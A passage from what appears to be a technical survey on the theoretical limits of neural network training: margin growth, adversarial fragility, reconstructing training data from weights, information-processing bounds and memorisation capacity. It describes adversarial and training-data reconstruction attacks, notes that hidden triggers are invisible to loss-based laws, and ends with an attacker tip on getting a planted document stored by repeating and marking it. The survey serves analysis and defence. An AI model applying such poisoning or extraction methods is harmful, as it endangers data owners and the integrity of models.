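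This comparison is a bit unfair because it ignores the intermediate results that a computer erases along the way. D'Ambrosia and colleagues leave them out deliberately to get a clean lower bound. To include them, we can assume that every arithmetic operation erases a 32-bit number, which takes at least $9\times10^{-20}$ joules. At its rated peak of 15.7 trillion such operations per second, a V100 uses about $2\times10^{-11}$ joules for each, or 200 million times the minimum. Newer chips are more efficient, but by a far smaller factor. If an inspector used Landauer's limit to infer from an electricity bill how much a data centre could have computed, the resulting ceiling would be hundreds of millions of times too high to be useful.

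Even a tight limit on energy would not determine the learned function. If training starts from a slope of zero, flipping the sign of every target $Y$ in the regression reverses the slope of the fitted line. The entropies stay the same, so the minimum energy does too.

### How the candidates fare on the four tests

| Candidate | (a) Holds in practice | (b) Computable from outside | (c) Covers every network | (d) Bounds a harm |
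|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy of SGD | For plain SGD, at learning rates where the loss levels off | Only with a rough estimate of entropy | No, it describes a population | No |
| Loss plus squared gradient | For small steps, but not at the edge of stability | Yes | Yes, if the loss is smooth | No |
| Thermal loss | Roughly, in one small language model | Yes, from the learning rate and gradient noise | No, it is an average | No |
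| Ethical entropy | No evidence from a trained model | No agreed way to measure it | No | No |
| Landauer's limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, it bounds heat |

Only Landauer's limit clearly passes the first three tests, because it is a law of physics. It fails (d) because it concerns only heat.

Free energy fails test (d) because, in the Gibbs distribution, the probability density at a given setting of the weights depends only on the training loss. Two settings with equal loss have the same density, even if one contains a hidden trigger that the training data never activates. Any difference in how often training produces the two kinds of network has to come from how many settings there are of each kind, and no one can yet count them for a large model.

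## The classification margin, which only grows late in training

A classifier's weights can keep changing after it gets every training example right, because the usual classification losses approach zero but never reach it. During this late phase, the margin can only rise. Unlike layer balance and free energy, the margin has provable consequences for what the finished network does.

### The normalised margin

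A binary classification network labels each input $+1$ or $-1$ by the sign of a single output $f(x;\theta)$. Its margin on example $i$, whose true label is $y_i$, is $q_i = y_i f(x_i;\theta)$, which is positive when the network classifies the example correctly. The margin on the whole training set, $q_{\min}$, is the smallest $q_i$.

Scaling up the weights can inflate this number without improving the classifier. A network is *homogeneous* of order $L$ if

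$$f(x;c\theta) = c^L f(x;\theta)\quad\text{for every } c>0.$$

The two-weight network $f(x) = uvx$ has order 2, since doubling both weights quadruples the output. A ReLU network without offsets has an order equal to its number of layers. Scaling all the weights of a homogeneous network never changes the sign of its output, so a fair comparison has to divide the scale out. The *normalised margin* does this:

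$$\gamma(\theta) = \frac{q_{\min}}{\lVert\theta\rVert^L}.$$

### The monotonicity theorem

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that a smoothed version of this margin never decreases once the training loss is small enough. To avoid a clash with the order $L$, write the loss as $\mathcal{L} = \sum_i e^{-q_i}$, summed over the $N$ examples. The smoothed margin is

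$$\tilde\gamma(\theta) = \frac{\log(1/\mathcal{L})}{\lVert\theta\rVert^L}.$$

The largest term in the sum is $e^{-q_{\min}}$, so $\tilde\gamma$ lies below $\gamma$ by at most $\log N/\lVert\theta\rVert^L$.

The theorem assumes gradient flow, a homogeneous network and a moment in training when $\mathcal{L} < 1$. At that moment every term of the sum is below 1, so every training example is classified correctly. From then on, $\tilde\gamma$ never falls, the loss tends to zero and the weights grow without limit, which shrinks the gap between $\tilde\gamma$ and $\gamma$ to zero. The result also covers the logistic and cross-entropy losses that developers use, with a threshold of $\ln 2$.

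The proof takes three steps. Under gradient flow, the loss falls at the rate $\lVert\dot\theta\rVert^2$. Homogeneity implies $\theta\cdot\nabla f = Lf$, so

$$\theta\cdot\dot\theta = L\sum_i e^{-q_i}q_i \;\ge\; L\,\mathcal{L}\log(1/\mathcal{L}),$$

because every $q_i$ is at least $\log(1/\mathcal{L})$. Differentiating $\log\tilde\gamma = \log\log(1/\mathcal{L}) - L\log\lVert\theta\rVert$ and using both facts gives

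$$\frac{d\log\tilde\gamma}{dt} \;\ge\; \frac{L}{\theta\cdot\dot\theta}\left(\lVert\dot\theta\rVert^2 - \frac{(\theta\cdot\dot\theta)^2}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\right) \;\ge\; 0.$$

The bracket is the squared speed of the weights perpendicular to $\theta$. The smoothed margin therefore rises whenever the weights change direction, and stays constant only while they grow in a fixed direction.

A linear classifier $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, which has order 1, shows this with two data points, $(1,0)$ with label $+1$ and $(0,-1)$ with label $-1$. Their margins are $w_1$ and $w_2$. Gradient flow from $w = (3,1)$ gives $w_1 = \ln(e^3+t)$ and $w_2 = \ln(e+t)$.

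| Time | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Normalised margin | Smoothed margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.316 | 0.276 |
| 10 | 3.40 | 2.54 | 0.598 | 0.516 |
| 100 | 4.79 | 4.63 | 0.695 | 0.603 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 9.21 | 0.707 | 0.654 |

Both margins approach $1/\sqrt2 = 0.707$, the largest value that any direction of $w$ can give.

### The maximum-margin limit

Making the normalised margin as large as possible is equivalent to solving

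$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\lVert\theta\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to } q_i \ge 1 \text{ for every example}.$$

Lyu and Li proved that any direction the weights settle into is the direction of a stationary point of this problem. Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky showed in 2020 that, for almost all networks in use, the weights do settle into a single direction. Mathematicians call the stationary points *KKT points*, after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker. At such a point there are multipliers $\lambda_i \ge 0$ with

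$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\,y_i\,\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta),$$

and $\lambda_i = 0$ for every example whose margin exceeds 1. In words, the trained weights are a weighted sum of gradients at the hardest training examples. In the linear case the gradient is the input itself, and the limit $w = (1,1)$ is $1\cdot(1,0)$ plus $1\cdot(-1)(0,-1)$.

A stationary point need not have the largest possible margin. Consider $f(x) = u_1v_1x_1 + u_2v_2x_2$ with the points $(1,2)$, labelled $+1$, and $(-1,-2)$, labelled $-1$. If $u_2$ and $v_2$ start at zero, their gradients are zero and they stay there. The normalised margin then tends to $\tfrac12$, although a network that used only the second pair of weights would reach 1. Lyu and Li guarantee that the margin rises, but they do not guarantee that it reaches the largest possible value.

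The rise is also very slow, because the weight norm grows only as $(\log t)^{1/L}$. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST's handwritten digits, using SGD with a fixed learning rate. After 10,000 passes through the data, the normalised margin was only about 0.00018. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the loss dropped below $10^{-800}$, too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent, and the margin reached about 0.0012. Networks with offsets, which the theorem doesn't cover, behaved the same way. Lyu and Li also have a proof for finite steps, but it requires a small learning rate and a smooth network, which rules out ReLUs.

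### Why a large margin does not make a network robust

In the linear example, the normalised margin of 0.707 is also the distance from each data point to the decision boundary. Maximising the margin therefore makes a linear classifier as robust as possible to small changes in its inputs, which is probably why many people expect it to do the same for deep networks.

Lyu and Li point out that, for fully connected ReLU networks, the normalised margin is a lower bound on how far a training input must move before its classification changes. They also saw robustness improve noticeably with longer training, on both training and test images. But the higher of the two margins in their experiments was 0.0012, which would guarantee very little. If pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), that is less than a third of one grey level in a single pixel.

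The bad news came from Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*. They studied *adversarial examples*, inputs that an attacker has changed slightly to make a network misclassify them, and proved a ceiling on robustness. Their theorem concerns two-layer ReLU networks under these conditions:

- Each input has $d$ numbers and length $\sqrt d$, so a typical entry is about 1.
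- The $m$ training inputs are nearly at right angles to each other. If $p$ is the largest inner product between two of them, in absolute value, then $m \le (d+1)/(3(p+1))$.
- Each class contains at least a fixed fraction $c$ of the examples.

Under these conditions, every KKT point of the maximum-margin problem is fragile. Subtracting a single vector $z$, proportional to $\sum_i y_ix_i$, from the positive examples and adding it to the negative ones flips the network's prediction on every training example. The length of $z$ is at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/(c^2m)}$, which stays bounded as $d$ grows if the inputs are exactly orthogonal and $m$ is proportional to $d$. Yet a wide enough two-layer network can classify the same data correctly and be fooled only by changes of order $\sqrt d$.

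The mechanism is easiest to see in an example from the paper, with numbers filled in. Let $d = 784$, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, and let training input $i$ be 28 in position $i$ and zero elsewhere. Half of the 784 inputs are positive. (This is three times more points than the theorem allows, so it only illustrates the idea.) Give each input its own hidden unit and compare two networks:

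| Network | Input to hidden unit $j$ | Normalised margin | Change that flips an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| With thresholds | $2x_j\cdot x/d - 1$ | 0.0006 | At least 14 |
| Without thresholds | $x_j\cdot x/d$ | 0.018 | 2.83 |

The margins are computed after balancing each unit's incoming and outgoing weights, which leaves the function unchanged. The network without thresholds has a margin 28 times larger because it performs the same classification with much smaller weights. But on every training input, its other 783 units are exactly at the point of switching on. Adding 0.14 to each of the 392 positions that belong to negative examples switches on 392 units, which each contribute only about $-0.005$ but together change the output from $+1$ to $-1$. In the other network, the thresholds keep the corresponding units off.

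The parameter-space margin measures how well a network separates the training points relative to the size of its weights. Thresholds increase the total weight size, so a preference for small weights discourages them, even when they protect the network.

The general proof also adds up many small effects. By the stationarity equation, the weights into a unit with a positive effect on the output are a weighted sum of the training examples, with plus signs on the positive examples and minus signs on the negative ones. The examples are nearly orthogonal, so their contributions don't cancel when the network's input moves along $-\sum_i y_ix_i$. This move lowers the input to each of these units and raises the input to each unit with a negative effect.

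The theorem holds for any width and any initialisation from which training fits the data, not just on average over typical networks. Because $z$ depends only on the training data, someone who has the data can compute the attack without seeing the network.

To test how far the effect extends beyond the theorem, Vardi and colleagues trained two-layer networks on random points with random labels until the loss fell below $10^{-30}$, for input sizes from 100 to 1,000. With up to $d^{1.5}$ examples (about 32,000 at the largest size), far more than the theorem covers, one small shared change still flipped the classification of every example on the margin, and at least 92% of the examples were on it. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference. The labels were random, so the networks had no pattern to generalise, and both the theorem and the experiments concern training points,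 not new inputs. Data with tight clusters fall outside the main theorem, though a corollary allows them if the examples on the margin are nearly orthogonal.

### Reading training images out of the weights

The stationarity equation ties the weights to specific training examples, so an attacker can try to run it backwards. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, did this for image classifiers. Given the weights $\theta$ and nothing else about the training set, they searched for inputs $x_i$ and multipliers $\lambda_i$ that minimise

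$$\Big\lVert\theta - \sum_i\lambda_i\,y_i\,\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta)\Big\rVert^2,$$

plus a penalty on negative multipliers and a penalty on pixels outside the valid range. The search needs no queries to the network and no guess about which images the developers used.

Each weight supplies one equation. Their main network for the CIFAR-10 photographs had three layers with 1,000 units in each hidden layer, and therefore about 4.07 million weights. Its 500 training images contain 1.54 million numbers, so there are more equations than unknowns. The linear example above has two equations for four unknown coordinates, so no attacker could recover the points.

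Haim and colleagues trained two such networks for a million passes each, one to tell animals from vehicles and the other to tell odd digits from even ones. Test accuracy was 77.6% on the photographs and 88.0% on the digits, so both classifiers worked, though not well. The attack recovered dozens of recognisable, slightly noisy training images from each. As the theory predicts, the good reconstructions were of images on the margin. The attack also worked on a network trained with small batches and on one trained for only 10,000 passes.

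Two features of the experiment make the attack look more effective than it is. Its best results needed very small starting weights in the first layer, which developers don't normally use. The researchers also ran the search 100 times, producing 100,000 candidate images, and chose the best by comparing them with the real training set. An attacker without that set would have to guess which candidates matched real training images.

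Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks*, removed the need for small starting weights by using weight decay, which is standard practice. Weight decay pushed more training examples onto the margin, and at some settings the attack recovered more images than it had with small starting weights. It also recovered more from networks with more classes, and it worked on some networks that misclassified part of their training data, a case the theorem excludes. But it scaled poorly, and with 5,000 training images from 100 classes, only a few dozen reconstructions passed the researchers' threshold for a good match, although the network had hidden layers of 10,000 units.

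### When reconstruction fails

*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proved that the stationarity equation often has solutions other than the true training set. Two training examples that have the same label and activate the same hidden units can be merged into one weighted average, and the equation still holds. A single example can also be split into two.

Suppose the linear classifier had a third input that was always zero in training, such as a corner pixel that is black in every digit image. Its weights would be $(1,1,0)$. We can replace the training point $(1,0,0)$ with the pair $(1,0,a)$ and $(1,0,-a)$, each with half the multiplier. The weighted sum is the same and both points are exactly on the margin for any $a$, so they can be arbitrarily far from the original point. Refael and colleagues prove a general version of this for two-layer networks. If the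 training inputs do not span the whole input space, infinitely many alternative training sets satisfy the equations, and some lie arbitrarily far from the real one.

The earlier attacks worked because prior knowledge guided the search: they started from candidates of about the right size and penalised impossible pixel values. To test the importance of this knowledge, Refael and colleagues trained a network on 500 random points of length 1 and started the search at various distances from the origin. Every run fitted the equations about equally well, with final scores between 330 and 332, but the reconstructions got worse as the starting distance moved away from 1. They also added a constant to all the pixels in a CIFAR training set. A shift of 0.5 left only vague traces of a few images in the reconstructions, and a shift of 5 left nothing recognisable. Many reconstructions looked like averages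 of several images, as the merging result predicts.

Refael and colleagues conclude that longer training makes a network less vulnerable, because its examples can split further as it nears a stationary point. Haim and colleagues had found that more training improved their reconstructions. Both findings can hold, since the first concerns how many false solutions exist and the second concerns where a well-informed search ends up, but developers should not rely on longer training for privacy. Secretly shifting the data is also a weak defence. An attacker who can read the weights can often read the preprocessing code too, and Refael and colleagues concede that an attacker might be able to infer the range of the data from the model itself.

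Reconstruction also depends on the number of parameters. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025) reports that it starts to succeed when the parameter count $p$ reaches about $dn$, where the training set has $n$ examples of $d$ numbers each. Its neural-network attack assumes that the attacker also knows the last layer's starting weights, which few outsiders would. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) likewise found better reconstructions from wider networks, in tests with 100 data points. *Data Reconstruction* (2026) describes the theory behind the attack as incomplete, however, so being below the threshold doesn't prove that a network is safe.

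### Other architectures and optimisers

Many modern networks are not homogeneous. A skip connection adds a term that grows more slowly with the weights than the rest, as in $f(x) = uvx + ux$, where doubling the weights quadruples the first term but only doubles the second. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, showed that the margin result still largely holds for such networks. They call a network near-homogeneous of order $M$ if its departure from exact scaling grows more slowly than $\lVert\theta\rVert^M$, so the leading term dominates as the weights grow.

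The modified margin subtracts an allowance for the slower-growing terms. It rises monotonically once the loss is small compared with that allowance, which is a stricter condition than classifying every example correctly. The direction of the weights then converges, and for smooth networks the limit is a KKT point of the margin-maximisation problem for the leading term alone. The result covers image classifiers with skip connections but no batch normalisation, and networks with the smooth activation functions common in language models. For smooth networks it extends to gradient descent with any fixed step size, provided the loss first gets low enough for that step size.

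*Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) extended the theorem to optimisers that measure the size of a step differently from gradient descent. Each optimiser raises its own margin, which uses a different norm of the weights in place of their usual length. The simplified, sign-only Adam from the earlier section belongs to this family, and its margin divides by the largest single weight. With the points $(2,1)$, labelled $+1$, and $(-2,-1)$, labelled $-1$, gradient flow turns a linear classifier towards $(2,1)$, and sign-only Adam turns it towards $(1,1)$. Sign-only Adam has a margin law even though it appears to have no counterpart of layer balance.

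Which margin real Adam maximises is unsettled. Tsilivis and colleagues cite earlier proofs that on homogeneous networks it ends up maximising the same margin as gradient descent. Those proofs include the small constant that Adam adds to its denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Late in training the gradients shrink far below that constant, and Adam then behaves much like gradient descent. An analysis of linear models without the constant found that Adam maximises the sign-only margin instead. That result may be closer to real training runs, which stop long before the gradients get so small.

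Today's language models fall outside all of these theorems. Cai and colleagues note that their softmax attention and normalisation layers violate near-homogeneity, because the outputs of these layers stay bounded however large the weights become. An even bigger obstacle is that the theorem needs the cross-entropy loss, summed over every training example, to fall below 0.69. The GPT-2-small run in the previous section ended with a loss above 3 per token of unseen text, and no amount of training on a large corpus would close the gap, because the same words often have several possible continuations. That run also processed about 40 tokens per parameter, which puts the model far below the threshold for reconstructing the whole training set from the weights. Language models do leak training text, but attackers get it by prompting them rather than by reconstructing it from the weights.

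### What the margin law excludes

The margin law does better on the four tests than any earlier candidate derived from training, though it fails test (a) for the largest models. It applies only to classifiers that fit all their training data. For these, it holds for small steps and several optimisers, and experiments with SGD agree with it.

On (b), anyone with the training set can compute the margin by running the examples through the network and dividing by a power of the weight norm, without understanding any of the hidden units.

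The law is strongest on test (c). It applies to every network in its class once the loss is low enough, and Vardi and colleagues' theorem applies to every KKT point, including the most robust one.

The law also meets part of (d), since it bounds robustness, which users care about. It caps robustness much as Carnot's formula caps the efficiency an inventor might overstate. If a developer claimed that a two-layer network, trained to the limit on nearly orthogonal data, could withstand changes of order $\sqrt d$, an auditor could reject the claim without inspecting the network. But the harm here comes from fragility, which the law does not rule out, because the minimum robustness it guarantees is tiny.

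The theory gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on how much training data a network leaks. An attacker can sometimes use the stationarity equation to recover training data, and the non-uniqueness results show when this may fail. Guaranteeing privacy for individual records requires a change to the training procedure, as in differentially private training. Robustness also requires a change, such as training on deliberately perturbed inputs, after which the conditions of the theorem that predicted the network's failure no longer hold.

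## How much information a network can store and pass on

The laws discussed so far come from how training changes the weights. Information theory adds two limits that apply to the finished network, however it was trained. One is on how much information the layers can pass from the input towards the output, and the other is on how much information from the training data the parameters can store.

### The data-processing inequality

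The *entropy* $H(X)$ of a random quantity $X$ is roughly the number of yes-or-no answers that someone needs to identify its value. The *mutual information* between $X$ and another quantity $T$ is the number of bits that knowing $T$ reveals about $X$:

$$I(X;T) = H(X) - H(X\mid T),$$

where $H(X\mid T)$ is the entropy that remains, on average, for someone who knows $T$.

Suppose a network's input is $-2$, $-1$, $1$ or $2$ with equal probability, so its entropy $H(X)$ is 2 bits. A ReLU turns these values into 0, 0, 1 and 2. When the output is 0, which happens half the time, one bit of uncertainty about the input remains, so the mutual information between input and output is $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$ bits. No later layer can recover the lost half bit, because $-2$ and $-1$ now give the same output.

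The *data-processing inequality* states this in general. If $T_1, T_2, \dots$ are the outputs of successive layers and each layer receives only the output of the one before, then

$$H(X) \ge I(X;T_1) \ge I(X;T_2) \ge \dots$$

The proof splits the information that two layers jointly carry about $X$ in two ways:

$$I(X;T_1) + I(X;T_2\mid T_1) = I(X;T_2) + I(X;T_1\mid T_2).$$

The second term on the left is zero because $T_2$ comes from $T_1$ alone, so it adds no information about $X$ beyond what $T_1$ has. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so $I(X;T_1)$ is at least as large as $I(X;T_2)$. The same argument holds if we replace the input with the correct label.

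In a network with skip connections, "layer" has to mean everything passed forward at that depth, including the copy that bypasses the block. Attention in a language model moves information between positions in the text, so one position can gain information from layer to layer, but all positions together cannot.

The inequality guarantees that if a hospital deletes patients' names before a network reads their records, the output can reveal no more about a name than the rest of the record does. Differential privacy, the subject of the next section, gives a similar guarantee for anything computed from a trained model.

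### Encrypted messages and usable information

The inequality ignores how much computation it takes to extract information, so its guarantee is weaker than it sounds. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with messages encrypted by RSA, a standard scheme in which the encryption key is public. An observer with unlimited computing power could recover the text from the encrypted message, so in Shannon's sense the encrypted message contains as much information as the plain one, and decrypting it adds none. But real readers have limited computing power and can use the text only after it is decrypted.

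A network's layers can make information already in the input easier to use. The pixels of a photograph may determine where it was taken, even though a casual viewer could not tell. A network that names the street adds no information about the location beyond what the pixels contain, so it does not violate the data processing inequality.

Xu and colleagues replace the unlimited observer with one who can use only a given set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction rules. Each rule turns an observation into probabilities for the possible values of $Y$. The penalty for a prediction is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the true value. Let $E_X$ be the lowest average penalty that any rule in $\mathcal{V}$ achieves when given $X$, and let $E_0$ be the lowest average penalty without $X$. The *usable information* that $X$ carries about $Y$ is $E_0 - E_X$.

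If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, usable information is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller $\mathcal{V}$, processing $X$ can increase it. Let $X$ be two random bits $a$ and $b$, and let $Y$ be 1 when they differ. The two bits together determine $Y$, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But logistic regression, which weights $a$ and $b$ separately, can do no better than assign probability one half to each value of $Y$, so its usable information is zero. If a layer first computes $\lvert a-b\rvert$, logistic regression can predict $Y$ perfectly and the usable information becomes 1 bit. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this does not violate the data-processing inequality, since the layer only makes existing information easier to use.

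Usable information is also easier to measure than mutual information, whose estimates become unreliable for data with many dimensions. Xu and colleagues prove error bounds for their estimates of usable information. For linear predictors with inputs, outputs and weights of length at most 1, an estimate from a million samples is within about 0.06 bits of the true value, with 98% confidence.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a layer can hold a lot of total information about something but very little that a given observer can use, if the encoding is highly nonlinear. So if developers test a layer with a simple classifier and find no trace of a dangerous topic, they have only learned about what that classifier can extract, and later layers of the same network may extract far more.

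We can learn little about a network's behaviour from the law that constrains mutual information. Usable information is a better guide, but it can rise or fall from layer to layer.

### The information-bottleneck dispute

The data-processing inequality compares layers at a single moment. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, claimed a regularity over the course of training, which would have been a much more useful law. They built on the *information bottleneck*, a principle by which the best internal representation $T$ of an input $X$ with label $Y$ minimises

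$$I(X;T) - \beta\,I(T;Y).$$

Such a representation discards as much of the input as possible while keeping what predicts the label, and $\beta$ sets the trade-off between the two aims.

Their experiment used networks with up to seven small hidden layers and tanh units, whose outputs lie between $-1$ and 1. The networks sorted 4,096 equally likely 12-bit inputs into two classes. To measure the information in a layer, they divided each unit's output range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each output fell into.

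Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw a short fitting phase, in which the layers gained information about the label, and then a much longer compression phase, in which the layers lost information about the input. They attributed this loss to the noise in SGD, which late in training outweighs the average gradient and makes the weights diffuse at random. They believed that this compression was largely why networks don't overfit. If they were right, the layers' information about the input would decrease monotonically late in training.

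In *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) reproduced the result and then changed one thing at a time. With ReLUs in place of tanh units, the information about the input rose throughout training, with no compression phase. With tanh units and gradients from the full dataset, compression was much the same as with SGD, so sampling noise was not the main cause. Deep linear networks generalised without compressing.

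They traced the effect to the bins. Here is a simplified version of their argument with one tanh unit, $h = \tanh(wX)$, a bell-curve input $X$ with variance 1, and four bins with borders at $-0.5$, 0 and 0.5:

| Weight $w$ | Information about $X$ in the bin (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.26 |
| 100 | 1.04 |

With a small weight, almost every output lands in the two middle bins. With a moderate weight, the outputs spread evenly over all four bins. A large weight pushes nearly every output towards $-1$ or 1, so the two outer bins hold almost all of them. Weights usually grow during training, so the measured information rises and then falls. With a ReLU, half of the inputs give zero and the other half spread over more and more bins as the weight grows, so the measured information keeps rising.

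The unit loses no information about $X$ in this example, because tanh never maps two inputs to the same output. The exact value of $h$ therefore determines $X$ at every weight, and the true mutual information is infinite. The numbers in the table are finite because the measurement sorts $h$ into bins, which the network does not do. Saxe and colleagues also describe a family of linear networks that compute the same function but have different measured information about the input, so the measurement cannot determine how a network behaves.

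According to *Information Bottleneck* (2021), Tishby's side replied that the critics did not know how to estimate mutual information correctly. That paper examined the dispute using networks for which mutual information can be computed exactly. It also lists 21 earlier studies that a 2020 review had sorted by result. Six observed a compression phase, six did not, and nine had mixed results. A 2023 review, *To Compress or Not to Compress*, still describes the findings as inconsistent.

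A regularity that depends on the choice of nonlinearity and measuring method cannot support a guarantee. But Saxe and colleagues found that a narrower claim holds. When they gave a network some inputs that mattered for the task and some that did not, its hidden layers lost information about the irrelevant ones. This happened while the network was fitting the data, not in a separate phase.

### A ceiling on what the weights can store

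The parameters are easier to reason about than the layers, because a computer stores each one with a fixed number of bits. A network with $P$ parameters of $b$ bits each has at most $2^{bP}$ possible settings. To be able to reproduce any string of $K$ random bits, it needs a different setting for each of the $2^K$ strings, so

$$K \le bP.$$

No architecture or optimiser can get around this limit. The strings must be random for it to hold, because a developer could build a fixed dataset into the architecture and reproduce it with no parameters (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024, *Physics of Language Models*).

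Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits, so a network can store at most 16 bits of information per parameter. Trained networks store much less, and several groups have tried to measure how much.

Memorisation is hard to separate from generalisation. A language model that completes "$2^{100} =$" with the correct 31 digits may have stored them, or it may be able to multiply. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem by training on random data, which has no pattern to learn, so any success must come from storage.

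Morris and colleagues generated sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries $\log_2 2048 = 11$ bits, so a sequence carries 704. Encoding a sequence with an untrained model that gives every token the same probability still takes 704 bits. If training raises the probability of each correct token to one half, encoding takes only 1 bit per token, or 64 bits in total. They count the difference, $704 - 64 = 640$ bits, as memorised.

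One study trained small transformers with 100,000 to 20 million parameters for a million steps on random-sequence datasets of increasing size. The number of memorised bits grew with the dataset up to a limit proportional to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits each. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, or 36,000 sequences. Training in 32-bit precision instead of 16-bit raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so the models did not use most of the extra precision for storage.

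Morris and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent may not find the best way to store the data, so the plateau at 3.6 is a lower bound on what the weights could hold.

### Why the estimates differ

Other groups have obtained lower figures:

| Study | What the model had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences of tokens | About 3.6 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts about invented people, each seen 1,000 times | 2.0 to 2.3 at the peak |
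| Allen-Zhu and Li | The same facts, each seen 100 times | At least 1 at the peak |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, with perfect recall | 2.04 to 2.19 on larger datasets |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.785 |

Allen-Zhu and Li wrote biographies of invented people with randomly chosen attributes, such as birth dates and employers. Each person's attributes contain about 47.6 bits. With 10 million people, the names add about 4 bits each, so the whole set contains about 516 million bits and needs a model of roughly 260 million parameters at 2 bits per parameter. They count only the bits in the facts, although the model also has to learn the English sentences that express them. This probably explains part of the difference from the bits per parameter found by Morris and colleagues, whose sequences contain only the information being counted.

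The length of training matters too, as the two rows for Allen-Zhu and Li show. They also compressed trained models from 16 bits per parameter to 8, which had almost no effect on how much the models retained. Compressing to 4 bits cut the amount retained to 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter.

In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on random facts of the form (subject, relation, object). They allowed up to 40,000 passes through the data and searched for the best training settings at each size. The number of facts a network could recall perfectly grew exponentially with its width, the length of the vector that represents each token. This growth at first looks incompatible with any fixed figure for capacity.

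By the counting argument, most of the information in those facts must be in the embedding table. On the largest dataset, 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, a width of 19 was enough. Each answer is one of 16,640 entities and carries 14 bits, so the facts contain 700,000 bits. The attention and feed-forward layers have only 4,617 parameters, so without the embedding table each parameter would have to hold 152 bits, which is impossible for a 32-bit number. The embedding table stores a vector of 19 numbers for every entity and relation, and including its 316,217 entries reduces the figure to 2.18 bits per parameter.

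The exponential growth in storage therefore requires a table that grows with the number of entities. Basareh and colleagues suggest that language models may hold much more knowledge than earlier estimates indicate. But their total is close to that of Allen-Zhu and Li, and they did not test whether the growth continues when the vocabulary is fixed, as it is in a real language model.

The training method strongly affects how large the network must be. In experiments that tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the attention and feed-forward layers had to grow faster than linearly with the number of facts.

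Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured the lowest figure, using two-layer transformers trained to learn a random label for each input. They count only the bits in the labels, but this cannot fully explain the low figure because Basareh and colleagues also count only the answers. The difference may come from how each group trained and tuned its models.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two better-known estimates into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, and uses factual knowledge to estimate the size of models that outsiders can only query. An uncertainty of a factor of two is tolerable for that purpose. A safety guarantee should use the strict ceiling of 16 bits per parameter, because the measured figures come from particular training runs and a better method could exceed them.

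### The average record and the dangerous one

Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that its developers trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store

$$8\times10^9 \times 3.6 = 2.88\times10^{10}\ \text{bits},$$

or 3.6 GB. Spread over the training text, this is 0.0019 bits per token, so a record of 1,000 tokens gets about 2 bits. Even if the model's general knowledge of English reduced the uncertainty to 2 bits per token, storing the record exactly would take 2,000 bits. At the strict ceiling of 16 bits per parameter, the record's share is still only 8.5 bits. The model therefore cannot have stored its average training record, whatever its architecture and however its developers trained it.

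In experiments on real text, Morris and colleagues also found that as the training set outgrew a model's capacity, the model memorised less of each sample and began to generalise. They studied an attack that guesses from a model's loss whether a given text was in its training data. By their fitted formula, the attack does no better than chance on a typical record once there are about 100 training tokens per parameter. The 8-billion-parameter model was trained on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter. By contrast, the attacks that recovered training images from weights, described in the previous section, worked on networks with thousands of parameters for each image.

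But an average can conceal wide variation. Suppose one document in the corpus contains instructions for making a weapon and takes up 1 MB. Storing it exactly requires

$$\frac{1\ \text{MB}}{3.6\ \text{GB}} \approx 0.03\%$$

of the model's capacity. The model has room for 3,600 such documents. A 128-bit password would need the capacity of about 36 parameters.

Models do use their capacity this unevenly. Morris and colleagues trained a model with 20 million parameters on more English text than it could hold. Of the 20 samples it memorised most, 17 contained text in other languages, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. Given a single token, the model could reproduce an entire sequence of Japanese. These samples contained rare words. Repetition does not explain the result, because the researchers had removed duplicates from the data.

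Whether training stores a particular document depends on more than the available space. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful facts with seven times as much junk text. The capacity fell by a factor of 20 for facts that appeared 100 times, but by a factor of only 1.3 for facts that appeared 1,000 times. When they added a marker to the start of every useful passage, the capacity for facts that appeared 100 times fell only by a factor of two. An attacker who could add text to the training data might exploit both effects by repeating a document and marking it.

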